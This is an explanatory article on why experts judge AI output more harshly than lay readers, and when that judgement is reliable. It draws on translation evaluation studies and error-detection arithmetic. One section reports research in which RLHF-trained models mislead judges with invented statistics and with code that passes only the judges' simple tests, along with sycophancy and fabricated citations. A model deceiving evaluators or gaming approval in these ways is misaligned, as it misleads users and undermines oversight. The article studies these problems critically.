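# "The more you know, the less convincing the AI": when expert judgement of model output is reliable and when it misleads

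## What the heuristic claims, step by step

"The more you know, the less convincing the AI" is a rule of thumb for judging AI-generated text, code and advice. People who hold it have noticed that AI systems write confidently on every subject, and that the mistakes turn up in the one subject they know well. Many then distrust the systems on other subjects too. According to the heuristic, AI output looks worse the more the reader knows about its subject, so readers should distrust it on subjects they do not know.

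The systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjust it with feedback, and then run the finished model for users, often with tools such as web search. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who publishes as Aphyr, points out in an April 2026 essay that a model produces some output for any input, so it tends to complete a task even when "I don't know" would be the better reply.

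In this heuristic, an expert is someone with training and practice in the subject of the output, and a lay reader is someone without them. Most people are both, depending on the subject. A tax accountant is an expert when reading a chatbot's answer about depreciation but a lay reader when reading its answer about a rash. An expert in the subject may know nothing about how language models work.

### The experience

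Drew Breunig, a technology writer, described the pattern in April 2025. People who rely on ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools kept telling him that AI was incredible and handled nearly everything. When he asked what it did badly, they answered that "it still gets things wrong when it comes to my line of work". He heard this from lawyers, accountants, marketers, researchers, salespeople and engineers. Breunig compares it to observational comedy, which people enjoy until a joke touches on a subject they know well. In the cartoon *King of the Hill*, a comedian jokes about armpits that smell of propane, and Hank Hill, who sells propane, interrupts to explain that it has no smell of its own and that an odour is added for safety.

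The web developer Dave Rupert wrote in March 2026 that AI sounds like "an incredible genius" until you ask it about the thing you know, and "then it's an idiot". He adds that he has been through this countless times and still finds the tools intoxicating. Daniel Miessler says in *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap* (2026) that even a small step away from a person's core expertise makes an AI sound smarter, and that the effect grows with distance.

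All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody counted errors, and the people who answered Breunig's question could report only the faults they were able to see. Still, people in very different trades describe much the same experience, which is reason enough to take it as real.

### Crichton's newspaper

Rupert calls the experience Gell-Mann amnesia, a name that predates chatbots. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described it in *Why Speculate?*, a speech to the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California. He asked his audience to imagine reading a newspaper story on a subject they knew well, which would be physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and show business for Crichton. The reporter has understood nothing and may even have reversed cause and effect; Crichton called these the "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader notices one mistake after another, then turns to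 the foreign news and reads about Palestine as though the paper were reliable. "You turn the page, and forget what you know," Crichton said. Gell-Mann had only discussed the effect with Crichton, who admitted that using a famous name made both the effect and himself sound more important.

Crichton thought people made this mistake only with the media. In ordinary life, they soon discount whatever a habitual liar tells them, and courts have the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (untruthful in one part, untruthful in all). He offered no data in the speech, a satire on punditry that he opened by promising "a series of bald assertions". The speech is therefore not evidence for Rupert's claim that the AI version of the effect is "pretty well documented".

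People keep rediscovering the idea. In December 2025 the web developer Chris Coyier drew the same comparison with newspapers to describe AI-written code, and called it the Jeopardy Phenomenon (quoted in Nielsen, 2025, *It's Uncomfortable To Sit With "I Don't Know"*). A reader then pointed Jim Nielsen to Crichton's passage, and Nielsen rewrote it for chatbots in *The "A" in "AI" Stands For Amnesia*. In his version, the user reads an answer full of errors with exasperation, starts a new chat, and trusts the next answer. This changes more than the medium, because Nielsen's user may be asking about the same subject again, whereas Crichton's reader moves on to another.

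Amnesia in Crichton's sense is a failure to carry distrust from one subject to the next. The AI sceptic recommends carrying it. The two ideas are compatible, since a sceptic can tell anyone who trusts a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject that they have forgotten what they saw on a familiar one. But evidence for one idea is not evidence for the other. Even if a survey showed that every newspaper reader forgets, we still wouldn't know whether the foreign pages were as bad as the science pages. Crichton did think the rest of the paper was "almost certainly" not worth the time, but that is a separate claim, about newspapers rather than their readers.

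### From "it looks worse" to "it is poor everywhere"

The heuristic has the same two parts. The descriptive part is about how the output appears to readers. A researcher could test it by giving the same chatbot answers to people with more and less knowledge of the subject and checking whether ratings fall as knowledge rises, without knowing how good the answers were. The inferential part is a claim about the model itself, that its output is poor on subjects the reader doesn't know well enough to tell. Either part could be true without the other. Experts might find a model unconvincing in their own field even though it does excellent work in every other field. A model might also be bad at everything without any of its readers, including experts, noticing.

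Coyier observed that AI-generated code tends to look fine to people who do not know the technology and wrong to people who do. Jeremy Keith (2025), also a web developer, extends the point beyond code in *The Jeopardy Phenomenon*, a response to Coyier under the same title. He is "astounded by the cognitive dissonance" of people who list everything a language model got wrong on a familiar topic and then praise its advice on an unfamiliar one. If the results are "super dodgy for your own area of expertise", he asks, "why would you think they'd be any better" for choosing where to eat in a strange city?

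Keith's question has a milder and a stronger reading. On the milder reading, someone who has seen the errors has lost a reason to trust the model about restaurants, and would check its tips. On the stronger reading, that person has gained a reason to think the tips are bad, and would discard them.

Other writers start from the same experience but don't conclude that the output is "poor everywhere". In Pluralistic's *Discernment* (July 2026), the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow gives a rule of thumb that chatbots provide useful information only to experts who have the discernment to ignore the defective part. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Doctorow finds it very impressive "as far as I can tell", then admits that he cannot tell, because an equally opaque exchange between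 a chatbot and a crank would look the same to him. He leaves open whether the mathematics is good, and complains that a lay reader has no way to sort good output from bad. He objects to chatbots as teachers for the same reason, since a student is not yet an expert.

Breunig's view is close to this. The good programmers he describes use AI heavily and compensate for its errors themselves, and he worries about people who use it to make consequential decisions outside their expertise. Miessler, who draws no conclusion against AI, wants people to test each new system with deep questions from the field they know best, because in any other field it will seem better to them than it is.

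### The four steps

Getting from an expert's wince to the full sceptical conclusion takes four steps.

1. Detection: an expert reads a model's output in the expert's own field and sees errors in it.
2. Verdict: from those errors the expert concludes that the model is poor in that field.
3. Transfer: the expert, or someone listening to the expert, concludes that it is poor in other fields too.
4. Persistence: they assume that the judgement will hold for later models.

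Detection holds if the output contains errors, the expert notices them, and the things the expert objects to really are errors. Checking the last condition requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known from a source other than the judge's opinion. Sometimes one is easy to find. Kingsbury once watched a conference speaker attribute to him a quotation and an article that a language model had made up, and his own list of publications is enough to show the error. A drug reference can serve the same purpose for a dose, as can a set of tests for a computer program, within the limits of what the tests cover. There is no comparable reference for the tone of a translation or the ending of a short story.

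Where ground truth is missing, researchers fall back on agreement between judges: they ask several experts separately and see how often the answers coincide. Raw percentages can mislead here. Two judges who each pass nine answers in ten, picking at random, will both pass 81 in 100 and both fail 1, so they agree on 82 without having read a word. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

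kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two judges agree on 91 answers in 100, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the judges are right, because judges who learned the same mistake will agree on it.

The verdict requires more than spotting errors. The answers the expert saw must be typical of what the model produces in the field, and the expert must weigh the errors against what the model got right. The expert also needs a baseline, such as an ordinary professional's work on the same task. Kingsbury writes that Google's AI summaries are wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Whether that is poor depends on how often the web pages a searcher would otherwise have read are wrong, and on how serious the mistakes are in each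 case. Experts can also find errors without reaching a harsh verdict, as Breunig's programmers do when they fix the errors and keep using the tool.

A fair verdict also requires the expert to judge the work without regard to its origin. Researchers try to ensure this with a blind comparison, in which the judges do not know which work came from a person and which from a machine. Crichton closed his speech with a story about how far people go to keep a study blind. On a flight to Europe he sat next to a doctor who had spent two years on a double-blind drug trial. Separate teams prepared the drugs and controls, gave them to patients, assessed the effects and did the statistics, and the teams were never to meet. At Frankfurt airport the doctor had chatted with a stranger who turned out to be on the statistics team, and the regulator might now throw out the whole study. Most double-blind trials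 are less elaborate, but neither the patients nor the people assessing them may know who got the drug. The equivalent for AI might be two unlabelled translations of the same page, one by a person and one by a machine. A lawyer who asks a chatbot a question and dislikes the reply has not run a blind test, but may still be right about the reply.

Transfer holds only if whatever caused the errors in the expert's field also operates in other fields, and to about the same degree. In Crichton's courtroom maxim, the obvious candidate is dishonesty, since a witness willing to lie about one thing may lie about another. The sceptic needs a similar cause for a language model's errors, and the source must handle every subject alike, which is the central condition in the essay *Gell-Mann checks*. People can also infer from good performance in one field that a source is reliable in others. In *Gell-Mann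 amnesia and its opposite* (2021), the mathematician John D. Cook describes a new podcast that was mostly right about the statistical matters he had looked into, so he trusted it more on other matters. Anyone who accepts transfer from bad performance needs a reason to consider Cook's inference less sound.

Breunig's lawyers, accountants and engineers each found errors in their own fields, so their reports together are evidence about several fields without anyone extrapolating from one to another. The reports do not cover fields where no expert has looked. In *Let's talk about LLMs*, the programmer James Bennett (2026) doubts the grander promises for AI-written code but does not extrapolate to other fields. He says that he probably does not know them well enough to comment usefully, and he wishes there were a word for people who expect language models to take over every job except their own.

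Bennett does argue for persistence. Advocates of AI coding tend to answer an unfavourable study by saying that it used old models and that the new ones are the real leap. Bennett replies that they said the same about earlier models and must have been wrong each time, or they would not need to say it again, and asks why anyone should believe them now. Kingsbury makes a similar point from his own trials. He writes that people were already dismissing bad results this way two years earlier, and that "if the frontier models weren't idiots then, they shouldn't be idiots now". His examples came mostly from leading commercial models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and he grants in the same note that such models are also "astonishingly capable".

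All three of those models now have successors. Applying Kingsbury's judgement to the successors assumes that the causes of the failures he saw remain after retraining, or that equally serious new failures have replaced them. Miessler avoids this assumption by advising readers to keep the list of hard questions from their own field and put them to each new system as it comes out.

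## How subject knowledge exposes errors that fluent text hides

Miessler's list of hard questions works only if the person asking them can tell a good answer from a bad one. This detection step depends on the clues in the text and what the reader already knows.

### What a lay reader has to go on

Readers who know nothing about a subject can still notice whether a text about it is fluent, confident, long enough to seem thorough, and sourced. When a person wrote the text, these cues are some evidence of study, because someone who had never studied toxicology would struggle to write four tidy paragraphs on methanol poisoning. A language model, however, writes tidy paragraphs whether or not the content is right.

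In an early study, *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten specialists in fields from radiology to ballroom dance to write ten questions each and rate the answers of two chatbots, ChatGPT and YouChat, from 1 to 5. Coherence averaged 4.5. Accuracy was much more uneven. Of the 200 answers, the specialists put 111 in the two most accurate categories and 38 in the two least accurate. Coherence rose somewhat with accuracy, but it was a weak cue because almost all the answers read well.

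Named sources can mislead more directly. ChatGPT told the study's radiologist that the American Thyroid Association recommends a needle biopsy for patients with a thyroid nodule larger than 1 cm. The radiologist replied that the association makes no such categorical recommendation. The association's name gives a lay reader a reason to believe the claim. Most answers in 2023 cited no sources, but chatbots that search the web now often attach links, which give readers more to check but also make the answers look better supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that readers can tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only if someone checks.

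*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024) compared how far people trusted doctors' replies to medical questions with how far they trusted accurate and inaccurate AI replies. Mean trustworthiness scores were 4.26 for the accurate AI replies, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' replies. The corresponding completeness scores were 4.03, 3.77 and 3.55. Only the accurate AI replies scored significantly higher than the doctors', but participants rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. Inaccuracy lowered trust in the AI replies by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small drop relative to the variation between ratings. Because a trust rating is not a decision to accept or reject an answer, these figures do not show how many wrong replies the participants would have caught.

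A lay reader can also ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but this is a weak check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models may abandon an answer when a user asks them to reconsider, and suggests that training has taught them to agree with people. A lay reader who sees a retraction therefore cannot tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

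### What an expert adds

Knowing a single fact can be enough to expose an error in fluent text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge a system's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. One question concerned BVI noise. In aeroacoustics, BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which happens when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to discuss the wrong kind of sound source in language consistent with its mistake. A specialist could spot the error in the first line, but a reader who didn't know the abbreviation would have found nothing to object to.

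Omissions are harder for a lay reader to notice, because there is no false sentence to find. When asked how a team had tested its microphones before using them, the system correctly listed four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and noise floor. It left out the frequency and sound pressure at which the team had calibrated the sensitivity, the equipment used to measure the frequency response and the conditions for measuring the noise floor. The results depend on those details, so the experts considered the answer misleading without them. One of the scientists worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never know the system had skipped a whole section of it.

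Experts also know where to look things up and can do it quickly. In Peskoff and Stewart's paper, a toxicologist received a list of causes of anion gap acidosis, a disturbance of the blood's acidity, in reply to a question about the *non*-anion gap kind. Someone else could have caught the error with a medical textbook and a few hours. The toxicologist didn't need to look it up, but would have known where to check if in doubt.

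An expert may sense that something is wrong before being able to say what. *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) explains this through fluency, which psychologists use to mean how easy a mental task feels. Experts expect familiar material to feel easy, so difficulty surprises them and prompts a second look. Novices expect the subject to be hard, so a sentence that makes no sense feels much like one they have not yet understood. If the text is easy to read, they may even think they know more than they do. The paper is about how people monitor their own thinking, but the mechanism also applies to reading. However, a well-written wrong answer removes the difficulty that would have alerted the expert, unless the content clashes with what the expert knows.

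The difference is not confined to science and medicine; professional translators and crowd workers, for example, can rank the same machine translations differently.

### Hits and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a judge detects errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers flagged as wrong. A judge who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate but also flags every right answer, so neither rate means much alone.

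Suppose a model gives 100 answers in some field and 20 of them are wrong. A lay reader flags 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones, which comes to 4 wrong answers and 8 right ones. The lay reader accepts the other 88 answers, of which 16 are wrong. An expert flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and the same 10 per cent of the right ones, which comes to 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones. The expert accepts the other 76, of which only 4 are wrong.

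These invented figures match the experience behind the heuristic. The expert objects to the same output twice as often as the lay reader, and two in three of the expert's objections are correct, compared with one in three of the lay reader's.

If the model improves until only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, and both readers judge as they did before, the expert catches on average 1.6 of the 2 wrong answers and still objects to 9.8 of the 98 right ones. About 86 per cent of the expert's roughly 11 objections are then mistaken.

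| Reader | Wrong answers in 100 | Objections | Share of objections that are mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 20 | 12 | 67% | 16 |
| Expert | 20 | 24 | 33% | 4 |
| Lay reader | 2 | 10.2 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Expert | 2 | 11.4 | 86% | 0.4 |

The expert is as skilled as before, but their objections have become a less accurate measure of the model's errors because the model has improved. When 20 answers were wrong, the expert's 24 objections were a fair estimate of the number of errors. When 2 are wrong, the expert's 11 objections are 5.5 times the number of errors. Someone tracking the objections would see them fall by about half, although the errors fell by nine tenths. The gap between the two readers also almost disappears, because most of the answers either of them now objects to are correct.

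Anyone who knows the expert's two rates can correct for this:

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the better model that gives (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.02, which is the true figure. But measuring the rates requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and experts who complain about chatbots have rarely tested themselves on one.

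The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. An expert who looks up every suspected error before objecting might wrongly reject only 1 right answer in 100. With the better model, that expert would make about 2.6 objections, 38 per cent of them mistaken. As the model improves, an expert's unchecked objections become less informative, but the expert's approval becomes more reliable. About 1 accepted answer in 19 was wrong with the weaker model, compared with about 1 in 220 with the better one.

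Specialists do sometimes raise false alarms. An opera specialist in Peskoff and Stewart's study asked whether Maria Callas, who was born in New York, was American. ChatGPT said no and received the lowest mark for accuracy, 1 out of 5. YouChat said yes, which was defensible, but received only a 2, though its answer may have had other faults. A linguist in the same study gave another answer a 2 for being invalid, but added that some linguists would agree with it. Where specialists disagree, some will regard an error flagged by another as a false alarm.

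The example also assumes that the hit rate stays at 80 per cent as the model improves. In practice, the errors that remain may be the hardest to see, partly because of how developers train the models.

### How training on approval can hide errors

Developers usually adjust a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They want correct answers, but they train the model on predicted approval from raters who have limited time. As a result, the model is not penalized for errors that raters miss, and if raters like a confident tone, it is rewarded for that tone even when the answer is wrong.

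In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without anyone intending it. They used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve set problems. The researchers checked the first model's choices against the answers of groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem.

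Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten university students with Python experience judged programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could write and run tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements on the same task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

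After training, the judges approved more answers, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming, but correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues report how often judges accepted wrong answers, and subtracting that figure from 100 per cent gives the hit rate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the hit rate fell from 59 to 35 per cent with the task-specific reward and from 53 to 30 per cent with the general reward. In programming it fell from 70 to 52 per cent. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers, which is worse than chance.

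The judges' comments gave some idea of why. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might argue for A and finish by recommending B. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which the judge cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was more tangled and harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests. The untrained model's version passed 58 per cent but looked worse to the judge because it failed the first test the judge ran.

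These numbers are no longer reliable evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very prone to producing models that exploit the reward. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Their result covers only that experiment, and they say explicitly that they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Papers that repeat the original figures, as *The Policy Cliff* (2025) does to support its own theory, are not independent confirmation.

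*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers evidence for the incentive that does not depend on the disputed code. It compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the evaluator gave a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent of the model's answers, which the paper reports as a 48 per cent increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. The experiment did not test whether experts would have recognised the language as misleading.

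*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In preference data from the AI company Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering to be reliable. If a question contains a false assumption, an answer that goes along with it will please a lay reader who shares the assumption but irritate an expert who knows it is false.

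Subject knowledge may not protect people from persuasive errors. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced readers and Python programmers, and the study did not compare them with more or less skilled judges. If training a model on human approval makes its errors equally harder for everyone to spot, experts and lay readers will both catch a smaller share of them.

### How experts check

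Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched experts judge AI answers about the experts' own papers, a task that should have suited them. Ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with between 10 and 45 years of research experience, each chose three of their papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A system searched the papers for relevant sentences and passed them to a language model, which wrote an answer with references. In two-hour sessions, the experts read the answers for the first time and thought aloud. They began by commenting freely, then worked through a list of specific errors to look for.

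All ten noticed, without prompting, that the system had misinterpreted something in a paper. Eight noticed that it had missed a main point, and eight noticed that it had got the general idea right but the details wrong. They compared answers with the papers and were strict about numbers, figures and equations.

The experts were much less exacting about references. Only one of the ten deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a false one only because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. Yet invented bibliographic details had been pervasive when the researchers developed their list of errors, and included a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article. Once the experts had the list to prompt them, many more found false citations, though the study's table gives eight at this stage and its text names five. The researchers suspect that the experts had not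 known that language models invent references, and that checking them seemed like too much work in a timed session.

A single hit rate would not show this unevenness. The same scientist can be excellent at catching a physical impossibility and poor at catching a false page number, even though the second takes less knowledge. The study could not measure these rates because nobody had compiled a complete list of the errors in the answers beforehand. It also used a small open model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was far behind the best systems even then. Its error counts are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but its findings on where experts do and don't look for errors are more about the experts than the model.

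Peskoff and Stewart's specialists had a similar blind spot. YouChat cited a specific journal article to support one answer, but neither the researchers nor the neuroscientist who had asked the question could find it. The neuroscientist still rated the answer completely accurate. That may have been fair, since an answer can be true even if its source doesn't exist, but a reader couldn't have used the citation to learn more.

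Seven of the ten specialists gave at least one answer the lowest mark for accuracy. Only three would have recommended ChatGPT for professional use, and none would have recommended YouChat. Yet seven in ten endorsed the chatbots for general questions about their own fields, slightly more than the six in ten who endorsed Wikipedia. Given the serious mistakes they had found, this verdict is milder than the heuristic would predict. However, there were only ten specialists, recruited from the researchers' personal networks, and each applied a personal standard of accuracy.

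In both studies, the experts wrote the questions themselves. At work, experts may see the model's answer before they have formed a view, and can then miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

### When an expert's sense of error deserves trust

Experts often sense that a paragraph is wrong before they can say why, and sometimes they never find the reason. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such quick judgements deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitions that failed. They expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

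The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. Intuition can therefore be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, however long they practise, because public information does not reliably predict the price.

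Experts reading AI output rely on both their knowledge of the subject and their hunches about which passages are likely to be wrong. Subject knowledge works as well on a chatbot's answer as on a student's essay. The aeroacoustics researcher who sees "Boundary Value Problem", for example, knows from years in the field that the term has one meaning there. But people formed many of their hunches by reading human writing, where a clumsy explanation often goes with a poor grasp of the subject and a precise reference usually means that someone has seen the source. Neither pattern is dependable in a language model's output. Experts can learn new cues from using the models, but developers keep replacing the models, and a habit common in one version may be rare in the next.

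Some experts can test their suspicions more easily than others. A programmer who suspects a bug can run the code and know within seconds. A historian who dislikes a chatbot's summary and discards it doesn't learn whether the dislike was justified, and may remember the summary as another error caught. Checking only the suspicious passages exposes false alarms, but to find the errors that looked fine, a reader would also have to check some answers that seemed right.

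Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician felt the tongues of suspected patients without washing between examinations, and so spread the disease that seemed to confirm the predictions. A reader of AI text who counts every rejected answer as a proven mistake will also see a growing record of success that the facts may not support, although the reader does not cause the errors.

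They add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others that look closely related. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. The NASA scientists fit this description, since they were good at spotting misread physics but neglected references. Skilled and unskilled judgements can feel the same to the person making them. People's confidence tends to depend on how consistent the information is, and it is a poor guide to whether they are right. A reader who lacks the key fact is therefore likely to accept with confidence a wrong answer that is consistent throughout, like the one about BVI noise.

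Kahneman and Klein advise setting aside how sure the judge feels and looking at the environment and the judge's history of learning in it. If someone says AI is hopeless at tax law, that means asking how many suspected errors they looked up, how many accepted answers they also checked, and how often their judgement was wrong.

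## Machine translation judged by crowds and by professionals

For twenty years, translation researchers have kept the kind of record that Kahneman and Klein would want to see, which experts who complain about chatbots rarely do. At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), competing systems translate the same unseen texts and people judge the results. The organisers also commission human translations, which the judges often rate as one more entry. The contest therefore provides a baseline, which most complaints about AI lack, and has many judges assess the same output. It has no single correct answer to check their ratings against, because a sentence has many good translations.

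### A claim of parity

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. The team defined parity as no significant difference between judges' scores for machine and human translations. The judges were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They scored sentences from 0 to 100, one at a time and in random order.

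Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison using Microsoft's own translations. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications ranked three versions of each sentence, one by a person, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. They could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. On text originally written in Chinese, scores calculated from the professionals' rankings were 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's, a significant difference. The other three judges' rankings gave scores of 1.32 and 0.94, which did not differ significantly. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, although 0.25 is still low.

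The test sentences were also a problem. Half of Microsoft's were Chinese translations of English originals, which the system was translating back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, Toral and colleagues' judges put Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translation, though not significantly. When the researchers reanalysed the crowd workers' scores for originally Chinese text alone, the human translations came out significantly ahead there too, a difference the mixed test set had hidden.

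The professionals sometimes preferred the machine's translation. One human translation read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which omits the loft mentioned in the source. Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version. They also ranked Microsoft's version above a clumsy human sentence about an event on the history of the Los Angeles Central Library, which two of the three non-professionals considered as good as the machine's. The study was small, with five judges and one language direction, but its professionals were harder than the non-professionals on bad translations, whether human or machine.

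### Marking every error

A ranking shows which translation a judge prefers but not why. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators justify their scores using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method that European research projects had developed in the 2010s. The translator compares a short segment of text with the source, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes in translation or grammar, and minor errors are smaller imperfections. The basic score is a weighted sum:

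segment score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

Each major error adds 5 points to a segment's score and each minor error adds 1, so a segment with two major and three minor errors scores 13. Lower scores are better. Translators mark no more than five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. A segment too garbled to analyse also scores 25. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, but leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning. A system's score is the average over all its segments and all the translators who marked them.

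Experts can also mark purely subjective objections as "neutral", a severity level with a weight of zero. This lets them record that they dislike a phrase without lowering the score, which should reduce false alarms if they can tell taste from error.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which separated the systems well and kept their ranking stable. At 10, the weight the MQM standard recommends, the example segment would score 23.

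### The crowd's ranking overturned

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to entries from the 2020 contest, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They chose ten sets of translations for each language pair, including three human translations into German and two into English. Three professionals marked every segment without knowing who or what had translated it.

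One of the human translations into German ranked last of ten in the original ratings but 3rd under MQM, ahead of every machine. One of the human translations into English rose from last of the nine entries originally rated to 2nd under MQM.

In the original ratings, crowd workers judged the translations into English by comparing them with another human translation, while a mix of researchers and translators judged those into German. For a fairer comparison, Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate all the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how the human translations ranked under each method.

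| Human translation | Original ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Into German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Into German, P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Into English, A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Into English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The crowd did put two of the human translations into German at the top, but it saw much smaller differences than the professionals did. In German, the best human translation beat the best machine translation by 0.20 points in the crowd's ratings and by 1.21 in the professionals'. Some of the crowd's ranking errors may be noise, because each segment got one crowd rating and three professional ones.

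Translation P shows one way lay judges go wrong. Linguists produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as possible, with new words and sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and mark down free ones even when they are correct. Such heavy paraphrasing makes P unusual, but the other translation that rose sharply was an ordinary one.

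The kinds of error also help explain the gap. In German, the machine translations received 3.3 times as many penalty points for accuracy as the two ordinary human translations, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. In English the ratios were 1.5 and 1.1, so the machine translations were nearly as fluent as the human ones. Someone who compares a translation only with another translation, or skims the source, will miss much of the difference in accuracy.

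Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard, so by their definition any judge who departs from it is wrong. The separate group of professionals is therefore important evidence, because they produced nearly the same ranking with a much simpler method. Agreement between experts doesn't prove the ranking is correct, but the translators using MQM had to mark specific errors against the source, so anyone who reads both languages can check and dispute them.

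Some professionals were much stricter than others. For translations into English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. That gap is wider than the gap between the best human translation, at 3.43, and the best machine, at 5.03. One professional's score for a machine is therefore hard to interpret unless the same professional has also scored human work. To account for this, the study had each translator mark all ten versions of the same documents.

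### When human translations stopped coming first

These results are now dated because the systems were those of 2020, before large language models took over the field. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the WMT contests from 2022 to 2024 in which judges used MQM and the human translation was one of the entries. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

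Only English–German has results for all these years, counting Freitag and colleagues' study of the 2020 entries:

| Contest | Rank of human translations | Entries judged |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1, 2 and 3 | 10 |
| 2022 | 1 and 3 | 16 |
| 2023 | 1 | 13 |
| 2024 | 6 and 9 | 19 |

In the other two language pairs of 2024, the human translation ranked 8th of 15 from English into Spanish, where GPT-4 came first, and 2nd of 15 from Japanese into Chinese, where Claude 3.5 came first.

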